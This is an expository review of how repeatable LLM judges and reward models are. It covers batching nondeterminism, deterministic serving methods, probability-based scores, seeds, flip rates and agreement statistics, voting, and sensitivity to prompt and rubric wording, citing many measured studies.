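When a judge writes an assessment before giving a score, two options for the next token can be almost equally probable at any point. Suppose it has written "The reply is polite" and the most likely next words are "but" and "and". "But" may lead to a paragraph about the refund policy and a score of 5, while "and" may lead to more praise and a 7. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 350 responses of 512 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two versions of a response often matched for the first few hundred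 tokens, but once one token differed, the text after it usually diverged quickly.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were identical. Since only the arithmetic had changed, this is strong evidence that batching caused the variation.

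Even eighty different texts may contain few different verdicts. In *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5% of the total. With Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Judging two similar responses probably produces more near-ties than school maths does, so verdicts may change more often. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), averaging eight runs of a judge at temperature 0 raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, so the runs cannot always have given the same scores.

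Hardware can also affect scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy could vary with the batch size or GPU type. The standard deviation was more than 10 percentage points in some cases on AIME, a small set of competition maths problems, but about two points at most on MATH500, a larger set. Batching is the most likely explanation for changes in hosted judges' verdicts, but providers may also move requests between different machines without telling users. Ayyagari measured the changes in verdicts but did not isolate their causes.

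### What exact repetition costs

Batch-invariant arithmetic adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, even when another order would be faster. When Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short outputs from an 8-billion-parameter model, the run took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one, which was 61.5% slower than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* later introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. The mode was 34.35% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

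In 2026 several groups found ways to make output repeatable while keeping more of the fast arithmetic. Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates text normally, then rechecks it in blocks of fixed size, which always use the same order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the system discards everything from that point and continues from the corrected token. It rechecks only the requests that need exact repetition. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed exact repetition, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 produced 911. Selective checking is useful on a server that also runs chatbots, but less so for a large scoring job in which every request needs to be repeatable.

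CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, suits such a job better. It processes each prompt separately, then generates all the outputs in batches of a constant size, filling empty slots with dummy entries. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than that of batch-invariant arithmetic. The advantage disappears when only a few requests are running, because most of the computation then goes to dummy entries.

Detent, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026, has the lowest reported overhead for making every request repeatable. They noticed that many fast GPU routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the serving software switches between routines as the batch changes. Detent fixes the choice of routine in advance, after tuning it for the expected traffic. Each token took 1.04–1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67–10.3 times in the deterministic modes of SGLang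 and vLLM, another serving program. The deterministic modes' slowdown looks much worse here than the 34% LMSYS reported, partly because Xin and colleagues tested larger models spread over four GPUs. Detent also has to be tuned for the kind of traffic it receives. In the worst case, it took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic as with the right ones.

All these methods change the serving software, so only whoever runs the model can use them. A team can use them on its own machines whether it runs Llama as an untrained judge or a trained scorer such as RM-R1. A team that reaches either model through a provider can't use them unless the provider offers exact repetition. Training might help indirectly by making a scorer more decisive and near-ties rarer, but it doesn't change how the server adds numbers.

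Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the weights, hardware, software and division of the model between GPUs stay the same. A team that wants to reproduce last year's scores exactly must therefore preserve the whole setup. This is possible if the team holds the weights, but a provider can retire a hosted model.

### Scores from probabilities

A team can also avoid sampling by reading the judge's probabilities instead of its text. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the formula for a Yes-or-No verdict:

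p(Yes) = q(Yes) / (q(Yes) + q(No))

Here q(Yes) is the total probability of the tokens that count as Yes, such as "Yes" and "YES", and q(No) is the same for No. If p(Yes) is 0.6, a judge sampling at temperature 1 answers Yes in about 60% of runs. At temperature 0 it always answers Yes, just as it would if p(Yes) were 0.99. The probability itself distinguishes these two cases, and it is the same in every run, apart from rounding.

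Ratings can be averaged in the same way. The judge that gave the refund reply a 5 with probability 73% and a 6 with probability 27% has an average rating of 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 6 = 5.27. Such averages are often more accurate as well as steadier. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that they usually beat a single decoded score.

Server load can still change the last digits of a probability. A change from 0.6000 to 0.6001 matters only if the team converts the probability into a pass or a fail and it is right next to the threshold. The same is true of a scalar reward model, which computes its score in one pass and generates no text that could diverge.

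| How the scorer gives its score | Does sampling change it? | What can server load do? |
|---|---|---|
| Text, temperature above 0 | Yes | Change tokens, even with a fixed seed |
| Text, temperature 0 | No | Change a token and redirect the text after it |
| Verdict-token probability, no critique | No | Change the last digits |
| Verdict-token probability after a sampled critique | Yes, through the critique | Redirect the critique |
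| Scalar reward model | No | Change the last digits |

The method works badly with judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then, so the verdict token only repeats the conclusion. The token's probability therefore still varies from one critique to the next, which is why Zhang and colleagues averaged it over 32 critiques.

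A judge can omit the reasoning, but the evidence on how this affects accuracy is mixed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that omitting it often improved scores, especially when the researchers took the average of the distribution. But Mahan and colleagues' untrained Llama did much worse without reasoning and voting.

Judges also don't always start with a verdict when asked to. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told small open judges to answer with exactly one character, but three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12–49% of pairs. A program that compares only the probabilities of the two permitted letters still gets a verdict on these pairs. It would return the same verdict every time, but that verdict was almost always for whichever response came first in the prompt. Overall accuracy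 barely changed in most of their tests, since the judges were close to guessing on those pairs anyway.

Many users of hosted models can't get the probabilities. *VERDI* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, no Claude model provided them, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not when reasoning was on. Anyone who runs an open model can read them, whether or not the model was trained to judge.

### The same seed, the same verdict

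A seed is a number that determines the random choices a program makes. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, so a judge can sample at temperature 1 and still return the same text every time.

Fixing the random seed makes a judge's verdict repeatable but doesn't change the underlying probabilities. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of choosing response A and a 40% chance of choosing response B. If it chooses A with seed 7, a thousand reruns with that seed will also choose A, and the flip rate will be zero. But about four in ten other seeds would produce B on every rerun.

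Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this problem "fixed randomness". They had three small open models pick the best of five answers to each question and repeated this 100 times, changing only the seed. At temperature 0.25, agreement between the three judges on one set of questions ranged from 0.167 to 1 depending on the seed, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reported anything from very little agreement to perfect agreement.

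The researchers also calculated McDonald's omega, a measure of consistency from psychology that reaches 1 when all the repeated judgments match. It was between 0.42 and 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and exactly 1 at temperature 0. The perfect score shows only that the models repeated the same computation 100 times on the researchers' own GPUs. These models were weak by current standards, so the lower figures may not apply to newer judges.

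A seed also affected verdicts in a security benchmark for AI agents. The seed came from the programming language and changed the order in which the agent saw its tools. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) found that two runs with the same seed always agreed, while a different seed changed 2.3–14.2% of verdicts on average, depending on the agent. The benchmark did not set this seed, so each new run used a randomly drawn value.

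Temperature 0 hides a judge's uncertainty. If the judge prefers A with 60% probability on each of 1,000 pairs, sampling once per pair gives A about 600 wins, but temperature 0 gives it all 1,000. This makes a slight preference look overwhelming, and rerunning the test gives the same result.

Exact repetition still helps with finding bugs and lets others check a result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for fixing the seeds and the number of samples, then reporting the spread of the results as well as their average. For example, a team could run every item with the same eight recorded seeds. If five runs on an item favor A and three favor B, anyone with the same setup can reproduce the 5–3 split, which also shows that the judge's verdict on that item varies with the seed.

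Seeds are less effective at making the output of hosted models reproducible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, gave each item and each repeated sample its own recorded seed. Its main judge, GPT-5.4, accepted the seeds but still returned different text on repeated calls with the same prompt, even at temperature 0. The verdict stayed the same in all four checks, but four checks are too few to show how often it would change.

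## How often verdicts change between runs

Four repeated calls can show that a judge's text varies, but estimating how often its verdict changes requires judging many items several times each. Published figures for LLM judges range from about one change in a thousand to more than one in eight. Researchers counted changes differently and used different judges, temperatures and answers.

### Three measures

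The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the majority verdict on the same item:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

If a judge compares two refund replies ten times and prefers the first one eight times, its flip rate is 20%. The rate can't exceed 50% if the judge must choose between two responses, but it can reach 67% if the judge may also declare a tie.

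Test-retest agreement compares runs with each other instead of with the majority verdict. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the verdicts split 8–2, 8 × 2 = 16 pairs disagree, so the agreement is 29/45, or 64%, and the disagreement is 36%. Some authors also call the disagreement a flip rate, although the same ten verdicts give a flip rate of 20% when each run is compared with the majority.

Raw agreement looks impressive when one verdict is rare. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two runs that assigned it at random, but at that rate, would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

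α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If the runs agree on 90% of items, α = 1 − 0.10/0.095 = −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and many researchers treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest form it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between responses:

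ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between runs)

If a judge's scores have a variance of 4 between responses and 1 between runs on the same response, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.8. If the same judge, with the same noise, grades responses whose scores have a variance of only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.2. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judge is noisy or that the responses are very similar.

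### Single verdicts

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at temperature 1. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. When the judges rated the responses separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

The mean flip rate was 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, or 13.6% overall, but most pairs were either much steadier or much less steady than that. The medians were only 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight pairs and GPT-4.1-mini never did on ten, while each judge had eight pairs with a flip rate above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning task where the most common verdict came up in only 22 of the 50 runs.

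Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs. A judge that favours the first response would sometimes change its verdict even if it always returned the same output for the same prompt. The 13.6% therefore probably overstates how often verdicts change when the prompt is identical.

The separate ratings also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across repeated ratings of one response. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, partly because nearly all the responses scored about 9, which lowers the ICC. The two responses in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single rating of each does not reliably show which one the judge would rate higher on average.

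Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with sampling on. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they chose the better of two chatbots in MT-Bench conversations, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively.

Even Qwen3, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. On the other 38.7%, at least one of the three verdicts differed from the others, so the flip rate was at least 12.9%, close to Yagubyan's figure. On average, two runs disagreed on at least 25.8% of the conversations.

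The models also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The two newer models were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three had very low alphas on fluency. This may be because nearly all modern summaries are fluent, which leaves little real variation for a chance-corrected measure to detect.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari had four hosted judges compare answers from ten models with a fixed answer from an older GPT-4 model. Setting the temperature to 0 and always putting the fixed answer first removed sampling and order effects. The 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark gave 5,000 comparisons, and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 gave 8,050. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times.

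| Judge | Run pairs that disagree, Arena-Hard | Run pairs that disagree, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. Gemini, the main judge in the study, gave more than one verdict on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those about 40% of run pairs disagreed. That disagreement rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons got more than one verdict, and much less in how evenly those verdicts split.

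Haiku's very low rate may be partly an artefact of caching, in which a provider returns a stored result for a repeated prompt. Ayyagari did not disable caching. Occasional caching would make any judge look steadier, and it may have affected some judges more than others. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a larger one might have made it steadier or less steady.

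### Totals and rankings

Changed verdicts may have little effect on a benchmark's result. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the awards for which a film was nominated. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, judges whether each item in a model's list matches the reference answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had it score the answers of three Claude models five times each at temperature 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the questions got a different score at least once, but no model's overall score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

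The size of the benchmark can explain this. Suppose rerunning the judge gives 12% of the questions a standard deviation of 0.15 and leaves the rest unchanged. If the changes are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

√(0.12 × 0.15² / 9,045) ≈ 0.0005

Five runs would then typically span about 0.0013, close to the observed range. With 100 questions instead of 9,045, the standard deviation would be roughly ten times as large, about 0.005.

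*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, found larger changes between runs on smaller samples. GPT-4o mini scored 200 answers per metric ten times, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the typical gap between neighbouring models in the benchmark's rankings. Scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much across three different judges as across runs of one judge.

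Yagubyan calculates that about 14 verdicts in a single run of a 100-question benchmark would differ from the judge's majority verdict, and warns that this is enough to reverse close rankings. The warning is reasonable for very close rankings, but many of the 14 differences would cancel out in the total score.

In Ayyagari's results for Gemini, changes in individual verdicts largely cancelled out in the model rankings. The top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs on both pairwise benchmarks, and no model went from beating the fixed answers overall to losing to them. The order changed only among nearly tied models in the middle of the ranking. On AlpacaEval, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and four of the ten runs reversed their expected order.

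The other judges' rankings were less stable on Arena-Hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five differed in 53%. Haiku's top five differed in at least 36%, even though almost none of its individual verdicts changed, because two models were so close to tied for fifth place that a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

A ranking that stays the same on every run can still be imprecise, because another set of prompts might have produced a different order. Ayyagari tested this by repeatedly sampling the benchmark's prompts with replacement and picking one of the ten verdicts at random for each comparison. Ayyagari counted two neighbouring models as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of these samples. With Gemini as judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the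 nine on AlpacaEval were indistinguishable.

Ayyagari then replaced each set of ten verdicts with its average, which imitates a judge with no run-to-run noise. The counts remained six and four. When the prompts stayed fixed and only the choice of run varied, the counts were three and two. Judge noise alone was enough to make some ranks uncertain, but most of those ranks were already uncertain because the benchmarks have so few prompts. Rerunning the judge would not separate those models, though adding prompts might.

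### Why the figures differ

| Study | Judge | Temperature | Runs | Changes in single verdicts or scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 50 | Flip rate 13.3%, 13.9% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 10 | Flip rate 2.8%, 7.9% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen3-32B, on MT-Bench | Sampling on | 3 | Flip rate at least 12.9% |
| Ayyagari | Four hosted judges | 0 | 10 | 0.13–9.7% of run pairs disagree |
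| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.7 | 5 | 10–14% of questions change at least once |

The last column mixes three measures. Disagreement between pairs of runs is at least as high as the flip rate and can be almost twice as high, so converting Yagubyan's 13.6% to Ayyagari's measure would widen the gap between the two studies. The share of items that change at least once depends heavily on the number of runs. A judge with a 5% chance of departing from its usual verdict on each run will do so at least once in 23% of five-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests.

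Temperature explains much of the gap. When Yagubyan lowered it from 1 to 0, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell by 79% and GPT-4.1-mini's by 43%, which brought both judges closer to Ayyagari's range. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 pairs.

The choice of answers probably explains much of the remaining difference. Yagubyan looked for pairs with no obvious winner. Ayyagari compared answers from ten models with answers from older GPT-4 models, and many of those comparisons were probably one-sided. The ListQA judge has an even easier task, since it only checks whether two short entries mean the same thing. In Yagubyan's data, both judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge and roleplay tasks, while GPT-4o-mini reached 39% on coding. Each category had only two to four pairs, though, so this is weak evidence about coding in general.

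The choice of judge also makes a large difference, as the roughly forty-fold range among Ayyagari's four judges suggests. Newer models were steadier in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, but upgrading doesn't always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was steadier than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but less steady on the first turns of MT-Bench, where the judges gave ratings and Ayyagari compared pairs of models by their scores. The higher-scoring model in a pair changed between runs in 14.7% of cases with Sonnet 4.6 as judge, compared with 12.2% with Sonnet 4.5.

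A team can't apply a published flip rate to a different judge or different material. To measure its own rate, it would have to rerun its judge on a sample of its own answers, at the temperature it plans to use.

### Trained scorers

All the judges above are general-purpose models. None of these studies reran a generative reward model on identical inputs to count how often its verdict changed, so they can't show whether training a model to score makes its verdicts more repeatable.

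*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains generative reward models to be consistent, without using human labels. The model judges each pair of responses eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favors the first response and +1 if it favors the second. The method adds the average of these eight numbers to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and uses the sign of the sum as the new label. It then rewards verdicts that match the label and penalizes the others.

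If six of the eight verdicts favor the second response, the current average is +0.5. If every earlier label favored the first response, the past average is −1 and the sum is −0.5, so the new label favors the first response and the six majority verdicts get the penalty. Matching judgments whose written critiques are most similar to the others get a further small reward.

On average, this method seems not to have taught the model to repeat its own mistakes, though it easily could have. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.5% across five benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for the same starting model after ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels.

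Liang and colleagues also tested what they call stability by sampling up to 16 verdicts per item at a high temperature and taking a vote. With more votes, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model improved erratically, and the version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning improved steadily but only a little. ConsistRM kept improving until it matched an 8-billion-parameter model. Because the test measured accuracy, it shows that ConsistRM's training made voting more useful, but not whether it made verdicts change less often between runs. The verdicts must still have differed sometimes, since voting can't help a scorer that returns the same verdict every time.

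They also report that ConsistRM's verdicts became less sensitive to the order of the two responses, but that is not repeatability.

A comparison of models in recruitment provides indirect evidence about other purpose-built scorers. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two "decision models", JEV and Laya, against OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. A decision model returns a probability for each of a set of preset answers and writes no text, so JEV and Laya are not generative reward models in the sense used here. Their output is closer to that of scalar reward models.

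Each model scored 572 CVs against a job description seven times. It rated each CV on seven criteria, and a formula combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a fit. Ul Haq and colleagues also shortlisted the five highest-scoring CVs for each of 11 jobs and counted how many of the five were missing from a typical run.

| Model | ICC | Standard deviation of a CV's score | Fit labels that changed | Shortlist places that changed | Validity (AUC) |
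|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.520 |
| JEV | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.632 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.987 | 1.43 | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0.636 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.942 | 4.11 | 5.6% | 29.6% | 0.647 |

About three of every ten places on GPT-6 Luna's shortlists changed between runs, despite a high intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.942. The wide differences in quality among the CVs raised the ICC, but a shortlist depends on the few candidates near the cut-off. The GPT-6 models also gave coarser scores, which led to ties that made the shortlists less stable.

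The last column shows AUC on a second dataset with known labels. AUC is the probability that a model scores a suitable CV above an unsuitable one, and guessing gives 0.5. Laya, the only model that never changed a score, was barely better than guessing. JEV was about as accurate as the two GPT-6 models, and its scores varied far less between runs.

JEV's steadiness may come from how its answers were produced and scored, so it shouldn't be credited to JEV being purpose-built. The GPT-6 models sampled their answers at the default temperature, which OpenAI doesn't let users change when reasoning is on, while the decision models returned probabilities. In scoring, the required-skills criterion has five levels and a weight of 30, so when all seven criteria count, a GPT-6 model that moves up one level adds 7.5 points to the score. For a decision model, the formula uses the probability-weighted average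 level, so moving 2% of the probability up one level adds only 0.15 points. An untrained judge that returned its token probabilities might gain much of the same stability.

### How many votes are enough

Voting reduces the effect of run-to-run changes, and a standard formula shows by how much. Suppose each run gives the judge's usual verdict with probability p, independently of the other runs, and there are only two possible verdicts. For an odd number of runs n, the probability that the majority gives the usual verdict is

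P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. With three runs, the formula becomes p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.86, that is 0.636 + 0.311 = 0.947, so the majority verdict of three runs matches the usual verdict about 95% of the time.

| Agreement per run | Three votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 86% | 94.7% | 99.8% |
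| 66% | 73.2% | 86.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |

In a close case, where a judge gives its usual verdict in 60% of runs, a majority vote over eleven runs matches that verdict only about 75% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 65 runs.

Yagubyan's result seems to conflict with the formula. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, three votes matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took eleven votes. Given the single-run rate, the formula implies that three votes should have been enough for 95%.

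This is because 86.6% is an average over very different pairs. In an invented example, a single run gives the usual verdict 97% of the time on two-thirds of the pairs and 66% of the time on the other third, which averages to 86.7%. A majority vote over three runs raises this to 90.9%, over nine to 94.8% and over eleven to 95.6%, which almost exactly matches Yagubyan's pattern. A second run rarely changes the verdict on the steady pairs, so nearly all the extra votes serve to settle the unsteady third.

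Yagubyan found the same split in the real data. For the 14 steadier pairs, three votes were enough to reach 95%. For the other 15 pairs, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. The target was uncertain on some of these pairs, because if 50 runs split 26–24, another 50 could easily produce the opposite majority.

This suggests running the judge more times on some pairs than on others. Yagubyan recommends a first pass of five to ten runs to find the borderline pairs, then 20 to 50 runs on those. A version that uses fewer runs would stop after three if they all agree. In the invented mixture, that would settle 91% of the steady pairs and 33% of the unsteady ones, but about one in eight of the unsteady pairs it settled would have the wrong majority, because three runs can agree by chance. Ayyagari similarly notes that if a particular verdict never appears in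 five runs, its true probability could still be as high as about 45%.

Voting can also make a judge more accurate. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test, a vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. With sampling off, the three models scored 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%. They conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but each score without sampling is within about one standard deviation of the average sampled run. Their data show more clearly that the benefit of voting is lost if every run returns the same verdict.

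Voting recovers the judge's usual verdict even when that verdict is wrong. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If a provider answers repeated prompts from a cache, eleven calls may all return the same stored verdict, in which case the vote adds no information to the first call.

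## Sensitivity to prompt wording and rubrics

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a scorer's output score when its prompt is reworded without changing the meaning. Running a judge eleven times on one prompt shows its usual verdict for that prompt, but a different prompt with the same meaning may produce a different one. Yagubyan found that equivalent templates changed 25% of majority verdicts.

Sensitivity to wording is easy to confuse with a justified response to new criteria. Suppose the team grading the refund replies has a rubric line that reads "The reply must state the refund policy correctly." If someone rewrites it as "The reply has to give a correct account of the refund policy," the standard is the same, so every score should stay the same. "The reply must not contradict the refund policy" looks like another rewording but is more lenient. A reply that only apologises and promises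 to pass the message on doesn't mention the policy, so it should now pass where it failed before.

Published templates also differ in this way. *CUARewardBench* (2025) compared templates for judging whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. One template set a stricter standard by also telling the judge to look for redundant steps and find the first error. When Qwen2.5VL-32B used that template, the share of its accepted attempts that were real successes rose by 9.1 percentage points, but the share of its rejected attempts that were real failures fell by 4.4 points.

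A judge can also fail by keeping its verdict when the criteria change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the responses unchanged. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. The paper assumes the verdict should reverse every time, which is too strict. If a criterion changes from "recommends seeing a doctor" to "advises against seeing a doctor", a response that doesn't mention a doctor fails both. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria and may have got some wrong. Still, these problems would have to affect most of the pairs to explain such low figures.

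### Rewording against exact repetition

Scores can vary between runs of the same prompt, so a good test of rewording also repeats the original prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of variation with judging prompts for 12 datasets. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each prompt, and five models ran the prompts at a temperature close to 0. Agreement across five runs of an unchanged prompt was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure like Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement across the five wordings was much lower, though the paper gives 0.24 in its text and the averages in its results table come to 0.40.

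Some of that fall may be justified. In the paper's example, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and its rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher bar. Annotators rated how closely the prompts matched in the task they required, giving an average of 76 out of 100. But ten people who scored answers under the same set of wordings reached a kappa of 0.80, so differences in meaning probably don't explain most of the fall.

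Judges were most consistent when they could check an answer against something. Kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence and 0.47 for whether it was correct, compared with 0.28 for open-ended responses and 0.26 for overall dialogue quality.

The effect of wording on rankings varied by task. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under all five wordings, the order never changed on one open-ended dialogue task. On correct answers to SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. The four models may have been nearly tied on those questions.

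A ratio of variances gives a more direct comparison:

ratio = variance of scores across rewordings / variance of scores across exact repeats

Dividing the variance of a judge's scores across reworded inputs by the variance across exact repeats shows whether rewording adds noise. A ratio of 1 means it adds none. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated this ratio for three judges at temperature 0 in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, but they reworded the answers, not the judge's prompt. The answers were 60 group travel plans, each in 55 versions with the same itinerary. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the variance was 1.10 across versions and 0.42 across exact repeats, a ratio of about 2.6.

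The three judges differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a ratio of 1.01 on medium-quality plans for eight, so its scores varied about as much across versions of a plan as across repeated scorings of the same version. Gemini-3-Flash always gave identical plans identical scores, but its scores for different versions of one of those medium-quality plans had a variance of 1.67, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Testing the judges only by rerunning them on identical plans would have made Gemini look like the most reliable of the three.

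### Scales, order and output format

The numbers on a rating scale are also part of the wording. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed them, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent" and every description stayed the same. They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6, so a 2 became a 4, and compared the results with the ordinary scores. Their measure subtracts the effect of noise:

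deficit = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary and a reversed run

The results for four of their seven judges, all at temperature 0, on a set of 1,600 summaries were:

| Judge | Two ordinary runs agree | Ordinary and reversed runs agree | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
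| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Gemma almost always repeats its own scores, so nearly all of its mismatches after the reversal come from the reversal itself, while most of GPT-5.4's would have happened anyway. Counting only how often the reversed scores matched hides this difference and makes the two judges look almost equally robust. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, scores matched less often after reversal than on a simple repeat in 34 of 35 combinations, and the gap was above two points in 30.

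Few teams would number a scale backwards, and people would probably make mistakes with one too, so these deficits likely overstate the effect of ordinary edits. They do show that the judges' use of a 5 depends partly on something other than the rubric's definition. Averaging the scores from the two directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but the gains were small and it takes two calls.

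*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested milder edits on seven judges: typos, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. Item response theory comes from educational testing. Here it estimates the underlying quality of each response from its ratings under all versions of the prompt. For each version, the researchers then measured how much that quality varied among responses with the same rating, and compared the versions:

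C_V = standard deviation of this variance across versions / its mean across versions

They treat C_V values below 0.1 as acceptable. When GPT-4o rated summaries, its C_V was 0.05 or 0.06 on three criteria but 0.29 on coherence. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.04 on relevance and 0.92 on factual consistency. A judge's robustness can therefore vary widely between criteria in the same rubric. C_V does not detect uniform shifts in ratings. If a typo lowered every rating by one point, the same responses would still be grouped together and C_V would not change.

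The researchers recommend more detailed instructions, which lowered C_V in 25 of 35 combinations of judge and criterion on a set of dialogues. They also recommend asking for step-by-step reasoning, but adding it to the detailed instructions lowered C_V further in only 12 of the 35. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised the share of variance that reflected real differences in quality, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

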